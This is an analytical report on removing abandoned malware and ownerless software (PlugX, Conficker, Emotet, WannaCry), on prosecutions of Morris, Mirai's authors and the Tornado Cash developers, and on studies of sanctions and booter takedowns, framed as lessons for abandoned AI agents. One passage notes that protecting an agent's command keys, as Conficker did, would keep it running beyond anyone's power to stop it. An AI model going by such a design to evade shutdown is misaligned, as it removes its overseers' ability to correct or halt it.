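Conficker can do damage without receiving any commands. Its constant attempts to spread take up memory and network capacity, which can make old equipment crash. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* describes a law firm whose internet phones had trouble because of infected Windows XP machines on the same network. The article also counts about 600,000 addresses still sending Conficker traffic.

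### Two ways to delete PlugX

PlugX was much easier to command than Conficker. The key that encrypted its messages had two parts, one written into the program, where any researcher could read it, and one supplied by the server. The program could not check whether its creators still controlled the server. When Sekoia took over the server's address, it could immediately send commands to the infected machines, which together were making about 1,000 requests a second.

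Over the following six months, Sekoia's server logged more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries, at least 25 times the daily count of 90,000 to 100,000. The worm was still spreading, so some of these addresses belonged to newly infected machines, but many must have belonged to machines already logged under other addresses. The daily count is a better estimate of the botnet's size, though it misses any machine that stayed offline that day.

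Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to remove the worm. The simpler one uses PlugX's own self-deletion command, which the server can trigger with one short reply that works on every machine. This method doesn't clean USB sticks, so an infected stick can infect the computer again.

The other method uses six replies to send a new program to the computer and run it. This program deletes PlugX from the computer and from any infected USB stick plugged in at the time. PlugX hides the user's files in a folder on the stick, so the program also moves them back to where the user expects them. It then deletes the copies of documents that PlugX had collected for theft. Aimé and Meslay considered this method very intrusive because it moves and deletes files on a stranger's stick. The program also runs only once, so it cannot clean sticks that are not plugged in at that time.

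A single round of deletion commands would remove the worm only once, like the checks before Michelangelo's trigger date. If the server continually sends the command to every machine that connects, it removes PlugX whenever a reinfected machine goes online, which raises the clean-up rate for as long as somebody runs the server. A computer that never goes online can still infect USB sticks. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the use of USB sticks makes the worm nearly unstoppable. They also knew of three other command servers for this family of PlugX that they did not control.

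Sekoia planned to let national authorities decide whether to remove PlugX, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection". A country's police or cybersecurity centre would use a web interface to select the networks it wanted to clean, and Sekoia's server would send the commands. PlugX would remain wherever no authority chose to take part.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes the American part of the operation led by French police and Sekoia. The FBI first tested that the deletion commands worked, did not interfere with the computer's normal functions and did not collect the owner's files. In August 2024 it obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the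 United States. It then arranged for internet providers to tell the owners.

The Justice Department identifies the hackers behind PlugX as Mustang Panda, a group it accuses the Chinese government of paying to develop this version. The FBI was still investigating them, but removing the malware did not depend on finding or arresting anyone. The operation reached thousands of machines whose owners mostly did not know they were infected. Notices and voluntary clean-up had failed to reach such owners in Conficker's case.

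### Coreflood, WannaCry and Emotet

Coreflood was a botnet that stole banking passwords. In April 2011, a US court let the government replace its command servers and respond to infected machines with a command to stop the program. The command worked only until the computer restarted, so the new servers had to keep repeating it. The FBI deleted the program separately, and only for owners who had agreed in writing. On the other machines, the program stayed installed but inactive as long as the new servers kept running.

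WannaCry, which encrypted files in more than 150 countries in May 2017 and demanded money to restore them, had a flaw that let a researcher stop it by registering a web address. Before encrypting anything, each copy checked whether that address existed and went no further if it did. The researcher did not know that registering it would stop the worm. This did not require sending commands to anyone else's computer, so the researcher needed neither a warrant nor the owners' consent.

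The kill switch works only where WannaCry can reach the address. Carhart and Hoff point out that the worm can't do so from industrial networks cut off from the internet, so it is still spreading inside them nine years later. Isolating a network is otherwise good security practice. Operators of an isolated network can imitate the address on an internal server, but only if they know they have WannaCry.

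Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware, had active operators. In January 2021, police in several countries seized its servers, and German police used them to send infected machines an update that would uninstall Emotet on 25 April. The delay gave owners time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed, which the uninstaller would not remove. The update worked, but by November criminals had rebuilt the botnet with new infections. An abandoned worm has no operators to rebuild it, so a successful removal is more likely to last.

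In each case, the defenders relied on something the software already obeyed. They took over the servers that controlled Coreflood and Emotet. WannaCry and PlugX had weaknesses that let an outsider give the signal to stop. Conficker's developers had protected their commands with keys that they kept, so defenders could count the infected machines for years but could not clean them remotely. A developer who wanted an AI agent to keep running after it was abandoned would have good reason to protect its commands the same way.

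### The legal basis and the objections

Someone who deletes a program from another person's computer without permission may be committing the same offence as the person who put it there. In the United States, the usual solution is a court order, such as the civil order the government used against the Coreflood botnet in 2011. At that time, judges could generally issue search warrants only for property in their own districts, which made warrants impractical for a nationwide botnet. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed a single warrant to cover hacked computers in five or more districts.

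The most obvious objection is that the owners have not consented. They might want to keep the infection as evidence, or they might not trust the FBI with access to their computers. The usual reply is that they did not consent to PlugX either, and that an infected machine threatens other people's machines. Asking first also doesn't always work, since some customers ignored repeated notices about Conficker. This reply is persuasive for home users who don't know that they have a worm, but weaker for a company that knows about the infection and has decided to wait until its next planned shutdown. Carhart and Hoff consider waiting legitimate if the company documents the risk.

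Removal can also cause damage. Carhart and Hoff warn that carelessly cleaning an old industrial system can do more harm than the malware, because the computer may be controlling a physical process when it restarts. The FBI's tests reduce this risk but can't cover every combination of old hardware and software. If a command caused a fault on only one machine in 10,000, sending it to 100,000 machines would still cause about ten faults. The malware's built-in deletion command should be safer than a new program because it makes fewer changes. Many of the most delicate industrial machines have no internet connection, which protects them from a botched remote removal but also means they can't be cleaned that way.

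Jurisdiction is a harder problem. The nine PlugX warrants covered only computers in the United States, but the worm was in more than 170 countries. If American police deleted files in another country without its permission, that country could treat this as an attack, even if the files were malicious. Sekoia's scheme avoids this problem by asking each state for permission, but infections persist in states that don't respond, and a traveller with an infected USB stick can carry PlugX back to a country that has cleaned its machines. IP addresses also don't always show which country a computer is in, so a careful operation will leave out computers whose location is uncertain.

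Finally, critics can object that a state used to deleting malware from private computers might later delete software it merely dislikes. The U.S. Department of Justice already presents the PlugX operation as one of several, after others against Chinese and Russian hacking groups. Supporters can reply that a judge approved each warrant, that the warrants expired, and that the government published the court documents and notified the owners. The Conficker Working Group took down websites with fewer safeguards. But PlugX was an easy decision for a judge, because nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping it. An abandoned AI agent might hold customers' money or be doing work that people still want, and a court would have to weigh those people's interests against the harm the agent was causing.

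## Court cases against authors, operators and code

The FBI removed PlugX without putting anyone on trial. Courts have heard cases against the people behind the internet worm of 1988, the Mirai botnet and the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash. By the time prosecutors brought each case, the accused could no longer have withdrawn the code.

### Robert Morris and the 1988 worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. He had tried to keep it from doing harm. Each copy checked whether a machine already had the worm, and usually did not install itself if it found one. Administrators could have kept the worm out by programming their machines to report falsely that they already had it, so Morris made it install itself anyway one time in seven. He also expected that shutting down a machine, which typically happened every week or two, would remove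 the worm.

He badly underestimated how often copies would try the same machine, so computers filled up with copies and crashed. A shutdown every ten days gives a removal rate of only 0.1 a day in the epidemic model, which is too slow for a worm that crossed the country in hours.

When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. University programmers took the code apart and circulated fixes, and most sites were clean within days. Each affected site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm.

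The worm was already gone when a jury convicted Morris in early 1990. Prosecutors had charged him under the federal computer-crime law of 1986 with accessing computers without authorisation and causing a loss. They wanted the maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Roanoke Times (1990). The judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, a sentence that Spafford (1994) describes as outside the federal guidelines.

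Morris appealed, arguing that he had never meant to cause damage. The appeals court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors only had to prove that he meant to get into the computers without permission, so it did not matter that the worm had behaved in ways he did not intend. Congress has since rewritten the provision, and the penalties now depend partly on whether the offender caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

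### Mirai

In 2016 Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, three young Americans, built a botnet out of cameras, routers and other household devices. Their program, Mirai, got into each device by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. They used the botnet to knock websites offline with floods of traffic and rented it to other people.

At the end of September 2016, Jha posted Mirai's source code on a hackers' forum. He later admitted that he did this so that, if the police found the code on his computers, he could say that anyone might have a copy.

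All three pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy to violate the law that Morris had broken. In September 2018 a federal court in Alaska sentenced each to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had recommended leniency because the three had helped the FBI extensively with other investigations. A court in New Jersey separately sentenced Jha to six months of home confinement and ordered him to pay $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers, his university.

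By then other people had been using the code for two years. Three weeks after Jha published it, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter and Netflix hard to reach for much of a day. In November 2016 Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, used a variant to try to take over routers in Germany and instead cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. A German court gave Kaye a suspended sentence in 2017. Criminals were still producing new variants after the three authors had finished their probation.

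A botnet built from one of these variants has an operator, whom the police can pursue as they pursued Kaye. But nobody can withdraw the source code, just as a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model. Arresting the authors earlier would have helped only if the police had done it before the end of September 2016. The steady supply of variants is poor evidence of whether the prosecutions deterred anyone, because nobody knows how many variants there would have been without them.

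### How Tornado Cash's developers gave up control

Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov were among the developers who put Tornado Cash on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. Every transfer on Ethereum is public, so anyone who links a wallet to a name can read that person's financial history. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA*, the appeals court opinion on the sanctions, describes how Tornado Cash, a mixer, hides the link between deposits and withdrawals. A user sends, say, 100 Ether to a contract that pools such deposits, receives a secret password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 Ether to a new wallet. An observer can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit if thousands of people use the same pool, but can easily tell if only one person does.

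A new wallet has no Ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and adding some from the old wallet would again link the two. Most users therefore used a relayer, a third party who pays the fee and deducts it, plus a service charge, from the withdrawal. Relayers never hold the user's money, and using one is optional.

At first the developers could update the pool contracts. They gave up that power in 2020 after a "trusted setup ceremony", in which more than 1,100 participants helped secure the system that checks the passwords. That system starts from secret random numbers, and anyone who knew all of them could forge withdrawals and empty the pools. Each participant contributed a number and was supposed to destroy it. If even one did, nobody could forge withdrawals. The developers installed the result and then assigned their own key to an address that nobody controls, which made at least twenty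 contracts, including the pools, immutable.

The developers also kept many other parts of the system running. They announced an organisation governed by holders of a new token, TORN, who could vote on new projects and optional features but could not change the pools. Another contract, which could still be changed, kept the register of relayers. Relayers had to stake some TORN to join. The register took a fee on most relayed withdrawals and passed it to token holders who had locked up their TORN to vote.

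### The designation of August 2022

On 8 August 2022, OFAC designated Tornado Cash. The listing covered its website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, at least twenty of them immutable. Three months later, OFAC replaced the listing with one that named 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its token holders' votes.

OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash mainly because North Korea used the mixer. The country's hacking unit, the Lazarus Group, had stolen nearly a billion dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, which helped pay for nuclear weapons and missiles. In 2021 more than 65% of the cryptocurrency North Korea stole went through mixers, up from 21% in 2019. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled Tornado Cash.

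Estimates of how much was laundered through Tornado Cash differ widely. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* gives the US authorities' figure of more than $7 billion since 2019. A Dutch court later put the amount at $1.2 billion in Ether from 36 thefts, or $2.2 billion under looser criteria.

The designation made it illegal for Americans to use the mixer for any purpose. OFAC said people could still work with the source code and could apply for a licence to recover money stuck in the pools. Six users sued. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers would trace the donation to him. Another had started using it after somebody linked his cryptocurrency dealings to his home address.

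### The Fifth Circuit's reasoning

The law behind the designation, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. OFAC therefore needed a foreign person or entity, some property, and an interest that connected them. In November 2024 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for the users in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury. The panel decided only the property question, because OFAC's case failed if there was no property.

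Five months earlier, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so Willett, who wrote the opinion, started from the ordinary meaning of "property" in 1977. Dictionaries of the period define it as something that somebody can own. Ownership need not be absolute, he wrote, but "it at least requires some dominion", and a central part of it is the right to keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools, so he concluded that the contracts "are not property because they are not capable of being owned."

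He added that even with the sanctions in force, anyone with an internet connection could still use the pools, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Law-abiding people, however, might break the law without doing anything, because a stranger could send them funds through Tornado Cash and they could not refuse.

As a fallback, the Treasury cited its own regulations, which define property to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever". Willett replied that the regulation lists things people can own, such as cheques, ships and patents, and that courts interpret a general word in a list by the words around it. He then rejected the contracts and services arguments separately.

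On contracts, the Treasury argued that Tornado Cash had made a unilateral offer, which a person accepts by acting on it, as with a reward for finding a lost dog. But a contract needs at least two parties, and Willett wrote that with immutable code "there is no party with which to contract." The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine. Willett answered that a vending machine's owner can restock it, move it or turn it off, whereas Tornado Cash "cannot 'unplug' the immutable smart contracts." If the developers ever made an offer, they revoked it in 2020 when they gave up control.

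Willett relied on a dictionary that defines a service as human effort, such as labour or advice. The pools involve no human effort once they are running. He considered them a tool for providing a service, and noted that someone entitled to a service doesn't own whoever or whatever performs it.

The opinion treats changeable contracts differently. Their developers can disconnect them, so in that sense somebody can own them. An operator who ran a mixer through a changeable contract, taking custody of deposits and returning them, could make a real agreement with each customer. Relayers also charge customers, and their register is a changeable contract. The court didn't rule that OFAC may block the register or the relayers, but none of its main arguments would protect them.

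The Treasury cited the relayer fees as proof that Tornado Cash profits from the pools. Willett found no evidence that the designated entity received any fees, or that any foreign national had locked up TORN to collect them. The fees came from the register rather than the pools, which pay their creators nothing.

### The contrary view and the weak points of the ruling

District judge Robert Pitman had decided the same case for the Treasury in August 2023. *No Place to Hide*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes his view that a smart contract's immutability "does not affect its status as a type of contract". Pitman considered it enough that the contracts gave Tornado Cash a means of using crypto assets and earned fees for its token holders. A federal judge in Florida also sided with the Treasury in a separate case in October 2023.

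Pitman's argument is more convincing about profit than about control. The mixer, the relayers and the token work as one business, and Willett draws a rather fine distinction between them when he assigns all of the fees to the register. But the token holders could not alter, close or restrict the pools, so it is hard to see how they controlled them.

Willett's practical point about the North Korean hackers proves less than he suggests. An OFAC designation only forbids dealings. OFAC can designate an oil tanker in a foreign port even though no American can stop it from sailing, and the tanker is still property. The pools kept running, which shows that the sanction was weak but doesn't settle whether anyone can own the pools.

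The point about revocation is also odd, because revoking an offer normally stops other people from accepting it. After 2020 anyone could still use the pools on the same terms, and the only change was that the developers could no longer stop them.

His main argument holds despite these objections, because the tanker has an owner and the pools have none. Even abandoned property can get a new owner, as PlugX's server address did, but no one can acquire control of an immutable contract this way. This also limits the ruling's reach, since a botnet that anyone could take over would presumably still count as property.

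inversecondemnation (2024), a blog on property law, accepts the result but calls the case a square peg in a round hole. Lawyers traditionally describe ownership as a bundle of rights, and the blog doubts that something as amorphous as an immutable contract fits that picture. If so, dictionaries from the 1970s are a thin basis for deciding the matter either way. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside OFAC's authority and said that only Congress could change the law.

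The ruling also gives developers a reason not to keep the power to change or shut down a contract. OFAC may be able to block the contract if they keep that power, but can't if they give it up. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that some legislation requires organisations like Tornado Cash's to use contracts that somebody can upgrade, so a developer who complies may be exposing the organisation to sanctions.

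Still, the ruling left OFAC with considerable powers. The Lazarus Group was already on the sanctions list, so Americans could not lawfully deal with its Ether, even if the Ether had passed through a pool. The case also did not affect OFAC's designation of Semenov personally in August 2023. Fifth Circuit decisions bind federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

For a self-funding AI agent, the money may matter more than the code, because people can own the coins in its wallet even if nobody can own its program. OFAC would still have to show that some foreign person has an interest in the coins, which could be difficult if the operator is dead or unknown.

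The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and then argued that the lawsuit no longer had a purpose. Judge Pitman disagreed, and in April he applied the appeals court's ruling, declared the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. The pools ran throughout the two years and seven months that the designation lasted. Transaction records would show how much people's use of the pools changed in that time, but the judges did not examine them.

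### Alexey Pertsev in the Netherlands

Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the designation. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, as the prosecutor had asked. It also ordered him to forfeit a Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency that the authorities had seized.

Pertsev argued in his defence that he had built a legitimate privacy tool, that its users were responsible for any abuse, and that he had no technical means of preventing it. The title of Moneyness' *I didn't launder the cash, your honor. The robot did* (2024) sums up this argument.

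The judges rejected this defence. Rechtspraak's English summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, explains that the mixer did exactly what its developers had designed it to do, and that Pertsev should have built in a way to act against abuse if he had wanted one. heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash* quotes the judgment on why the contracts were unchangeable and automatic: "These properties are the result of deliberate decisions by the designers". Handing the project over to token holders did not change his responsibility.

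The lack of control over the pools released them from American sanctions but counted against Pertsev in the Netherlands. The rulings don't contradict each other, since the American one was about what a sanctions law can block and the Dutch one was about what a person did. But a developer subject to both countries' laws would risk an OFAC designation of a contract by keeping control of it, and could help a Dutch prosecutor prove laundering by giving up control.

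The court based the conviction on the software's design and on its finding that Pertsev knew about the laundering, because he had taken part in chats about stolen Ether going into Tornado Cash. Hackers from the Lazarus Group stole $625 million in the 2022 Axie Infinity theft and put almost $450 million of it through the mixer. Pertsev nevertheless kept developing the software until his arrest, and each step made users harder to trace. Bitcoin Magazine's *Developing Financial Privacy Tools Was Today Criminalized by the Dutch Court*, which is strongly critical of the verdict, reports that the judges also held the developers' company, PepperSec, responsible in practice for the web interface and the relayer system.

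These findings leave it somewhat unclear which acts were criminal. In *Tornado Cash* (2024), the Dutch law firm Hertoghs Advocaten asks what exactly Pertsev did, and how specific his knowledge of each crime had to be at the time. Dutch law can treat someone as acting intentionally if he knowingly accepts a considerable chance of the result, and the court found that Pertsev had accepted the risk of criminal use. But someone can know that thieves use a mixer without knowing that a particular deposit is stolen.

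Judith de Boer, Pertsev's lawyer on appeal, asks whether someone who cannot change his code should answer "in eternity" for what other people do with it. Her question appears in *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, a report by the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund on a panel at a 2026 industry conference. The verdict covers only July 2019 to August 2022, when Pertsev was still working on the project. A harder case would be a developer who launched the same pools and never touched them again. The judges' argument about design would still apply, but most of their evidence about what the developer knew would be missing.

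Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. At the time of the panel, the appeals court had not set a date, and the moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027.

### Roman Storm in New York

US authorities arrested Storm in August 2023. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to launder money, to evade sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two.

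Storm has asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence. At a hearing in April 2026, she asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said no, but when she asked whether maintaining it was, he suggested that it could be. She told him, "You were better off before you started talking," but warned both sides not to read much into her questions.

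The prosecution argues that Storm did far more than write code, so it needs the court to treat maintaining the software as grounds for liability. In a filing two days before the hearing, prosecutors said that he had deployed and updated Tornado Cash and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. In April 2022 the developers made the website block wallets on OFAC's sanctions list, but anyone could bypass the website and call the contracts directly.

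Storm's lawyers rely on Cox Communications v. Sony Music, a unanimous Supreme Court decision of March 2026 about an internet provider whose customers had infringed copyright. The justices held that a provider is not liable merely because it knows about the infringement. It must intend the infringing use, as it does when it encourages that use or tailors the service to it. Prosecutors replied that the case does not resemble Storm's. Cox was a civil copyright case, so Failla doesn't have to follow it, but it makes knowledge alone look like a weak basis for convicting a toolmaker.

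The Justice Department's position is unclear. After the verdict, a senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, and that the department would bring no new cases over truly decentralised software that only automates transfers between users. Prosecutors in New York have still asked to retry Storm on the two unresolved charges, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison.

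They wanted the second trial to begin in October 2026. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash*, Failla instead set it for 26 April 2027 because she had not yet decided whether the existing conviction stands, and it makes little sense to hold another trial before she does.

### Release, upkeep or profit

If a developer has lost control of software, a court can punish the release, the developer's continued work, or the taking of profits. Each of these grounds applies to different people.

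Releasing the worm was enough to convict Morris because it immediately began breaking into other people's computers. Convicting someone for releasing software with lawful uses is harder. The New York prosecutor conceded that creating Tornado Cash was no crime, while the Dutch judges treated the decision to release it without safeguards as part of the offence. Only the Dutch approach clearly covers a developer who releases a program and has no further involvement. Most US federal crimes also have a five-year limitation period, so a prosecutor who could rely only on the release might be too late if the software first did serious harm a decade later.

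Upkeep is easier to prove. Code updates have dates, and messages show what a developer knew when making them. A conspiracy also continues while its members are still acting, which helps prosecutors meet the limitation period. But nobody maintains ownerless software. If upkeep were the only basis for liability, a developer could avoid liability by abandoning the software, while one who stayed to fix faults or block criminals would be taking a legal risk. Rules that hold a named person responsible for an AI agent from launch would avoid this problem.

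Omietanski, general counsel of the blockchain company Aztec Labs, had a different complaint about incentives. He argued on de Boer's panel that unclear law will drive developers out of the Netherlands and the EU. That may be true, but it cannot be confirmed from either prosecution, because developers who stay away do not come before a court.

Profit can connect a developer to software he no longer controls. A token that earns fees, or a shared wallet where an agent's copies send their surplus, gives prosecutors evidence of a motive and a court something to confiscate. The Dutch court could take Pertsev's Porsche and cryptocurrency even though it could do nothing to the Tornado Cash pools. Developers who act out of ideology and take no share of the income leave much less to seize.

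## Before-and-after studies of sanctions, arrests and takedowns

Tornado Cash is a useful test of sanctions. It was sanctioned from August 2022 to March 2025, but its pools accepted deposits on the same terms before, during and after that period, so any change in their use came from the people and companies around the code.

### How far use of Tornado Cash fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, counted deposits and withdrawals in the Ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023.

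| Weekly average | Before the designation | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

One person can use many addresses, so the last two rows are only a rough guide to the number of users.

Some people kept making deposits. According to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 Ether, then worth $63 million, in the first eight weeks. The average was 97 Ether per address, so at least some of the remaining users were moving large sums.

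Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, added two blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, and extended the count to 19 June 2025. They report that use fell by more than 90% within a month on all three chains and did not visibly recover after the delisting. But they had only three months of data after the delisting, and Roman Storm was still awaiting trial, which gave users another reason to stay away.

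The 90% figure may also be unreliable. Cristodaro and colleagues report an average of more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week before the sanctions, but they count only about 202,000 Ethereum deposits in total, which would take about 53 weeks at that rate. The New York Fed's average of 1,184 fits that total much better.

The two teams disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a larger pool hides each user better. Brownworth and colleagues found that people withdrew heavily at first but that balances recovered during 2023. The average balance was higher after the designation than before it in every pool except the largest, which takes deposits of 100 Ether. This comparison somewhat overstates the recovery, because the earlier average includes 2020, when the pools were still filling up. Cristodaro and colleagues say that the Ethereum pools, which had held more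 than 200,000 Ether, lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. But their own counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 Ether remained in the pools in June 2025, which makes Brownworth and colleagues' account more believable.

So people could still use Tornado Cash to hide money, but less conveniently. Deposits arrived more slowly, so waiting for a given number of new ones before withdrawing took almost four times as long.

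### How the penalty reached users

The designation worked by making the pools harder and riskier to use. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges began blocking transactions involving the listed addresses. Cristodaro and colleagues add that major wallet programs removed access or displayed warnings, and that some companies that pass transactions to the blockchain refused to forward those involving Tornado Cash. Each user who left also made the mixer less private for the rest, which gave them another reason to leave.

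Use fell by similar percentages on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this happened because the big wallet programs use the same compliance software on all these chains. This is plausible, but they did not measure the effects of wallets, forwarding companies and reputation separately.

An Ethereum transaction takes effect only when somebody includes it in a block, a batch of transactions added to the ledger about every 12 seconds. Ethermine, the group of miners that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped processing them after the designation. Since September 2022, specialist companies called builders have assembled most blocks, so they can also refuse transactions.

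Brownworth and colleagues found little sign that builders as a group were refusing Tornado Cash transactions. On their trend line, the share of blocks with at least one such transaction rose from about 0.7% in September 2022 to 1.4% in August 2023. The share was small mainly because there were few transactions. About 650 a week could appear in at most 1.3% of that week's 50,000 blocks. The block data run from a month after the sanctions began to December 2023, so they don't cover the periods before the sanctions or after the delisting.

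Block builders changed their behaviour when a court removed some of the legal doubt. After Judge Pitman upheld the sanctions designation of Tornado Cash in August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks left out Tornado Cash transactions. But the share of blocks containing these transactions fell by only about 0.2 percentage points, because one company, Titan Builder, kept including them. Without Titan and a smaller builder, the share would have fallen by 0.8 points.

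Titan built 10.6% of blocks between February and December 2023. If no other builder had accepted Tornado Cash transactions, a user would have waited about nine blocks on average, or just under two minutes. If Titan had built only 1% of blocks, the average wait would have been 20 minutes. Builders' refusals can stop people from using an immutable contract only if they are nearly unanimous. Brownworth and colleagues see the reliance on Titan as a sign of fragility, although anyone can become a builder and take its place.

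They also found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees than other blocks, and concluded that people processed these transactions for philosophical reasons. Habit would explain it just as well, since a builder who makes no special effort to exclude them will include any that pays a high enough fee.

Moneyness' *Tornado Cash un-OFAC'ed* (2024) proposes that OFAC penalise users instead of listing the contracts, because every deposit helps hide North Korea's. OFAC could fine American depositors, perhaps $10,000 each, and threaten foreign depositors and relayers with sanctions. This would avoid the appeals court's objection that nobody can own the contracts. Deposits are public, so OFAC could see which wallets to pursue, though it would still have to connect each wallet to a person. The policy would also punish people like Tyler Almeida, who only wanted to hide a donation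 to Ukraine.

### Other explanations for the fall

Pertsev was arrested two days after the designation, so weekly counts cannot separate the effects of the two events. The cryptocurrency market had also been falling since late 2021. Brownworth and colleagues adjusted for Bitcoin and Ether prices when they studied the value of the TORN token, but they compared average transactions without adjusting for the market. Part of the 74% fall in deposits may therefore reflect a quieter market. But a gradual decline would not cause a sudden drop in the same week on three blockchains, so the designation and the arrest together probably caused most of it.

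Users may also have moved elsewhere. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* found only a tiny increase in use in August 2022 at a smaller mixer that had been almost unused in July. But Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe private swaps and had no similar mixer unaffected by sanctions for comparison. There is strong evidence that people used Tornado Cash less, but much less evidence that criminals laundered less money, because the counts don't distinguish thieves from people who wanted privacy.

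### Comparing sentences, arrests, seizures and adverts

Police have tried many measures against booters, websites that rent out attacks for $10 to $20 a month. A customer names a target, and the booter floods it with traffic until it goes offline. Because police aimed all these measures at one market, researchers can compare their effects using the same count of attacks.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy servers to count attacks. In a common type of attack, the booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys pose as such servers and record who the victims are.

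The design is an interrupted time series. The researchers fit a model to the weekly number of attacks and measure how far the real number falls below the model's prediction around an event. In simplified form, the model is

log(expected attacks) = a + b·t + seasonal terms + c·D

where a sets the starting level, t is the week and b is the underlying growth, about 1% a week. The seasonal terms allow for the month and for Easter, because attacks rise in school holidays. D is 1 during the weeks when an intervention has an effect and 0 otherwise. For the FBI operation of December 2018, c was −0.393. Since e^(−0.393) is about 0.68, attacks were about 32% below the expected level.

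Five falls between June 2016 and April 2019 were statistically significant worldwide:

| Date | Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | HackForums, a large hackers' forum, closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017 | A British court sentences a teenager over the vDOS booter | 24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018 | Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks, after a two-week delay |
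| October 2018 | A court sentences Paras Jha for using Mirai against Rutgers | 40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018 | The FBI seizes 15 domain names and arrests three operators | 32% | 10 weeks |

The largest fall followed a sentencing, but Collier and colleagues do not conclude that sentencing reduces attacks. Only two of the six sentencings in their timeline for this period coincided with a significant fall. Other events may have disrupted the market in October 2018. The vDOS result is also odd, because attacks on Russia fell by 37% after the British sentence, while attacks on Britain fell by only 20%.

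There is even less evidence for arrests alone. The arrests of vDOS's alleged operators in September 2016 and of two alleged LizardStresser operators a month later did not produce a significant fall in attacks. Police in several countries arrested 34 booter users in December 2016, but these arrests came within 13 weeks of the HackForums closure, so the model can't separate their effect from the closure's.

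Measures that made many booters hard to find had the longest-lasting effects. Closing the HackForums section removed the place where booters advertised and customers compared them, and did not require a conviction. The FBI's seizures immediately took seven booters offline.

Warning adverts may have been the best value for money. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show adverts to people in the UK who searched for booters, telling them that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on the UK had been rising in 2017, when their trend line had a slope of 3.2, but the slope was −0.1 while the adverts ran. Over the same periods, the slope for the United States rose from 5.3 to 6.8. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Growth in attacks on the UK resumed a few months after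 the campaign ended. The American comparison makes a worldwide change in the market an unlikely explanation, but two countries can diverge for other reasons. Vu and colleagues describe the results of later campaigns elsewhere in Europe as mixed.

### How well the booter studies exclude other causes

Collier and colleagues looked for unusual falls first and then matched them to events, which makes coincidences more likely. Their timeline has about a dozen separate dates in nearly three years, so a fall that began in a random week would have roughly a one in six chance of starting within two weeks after one of them. It is very unlikely that all five matches are coincidences, but one of them easily could be.

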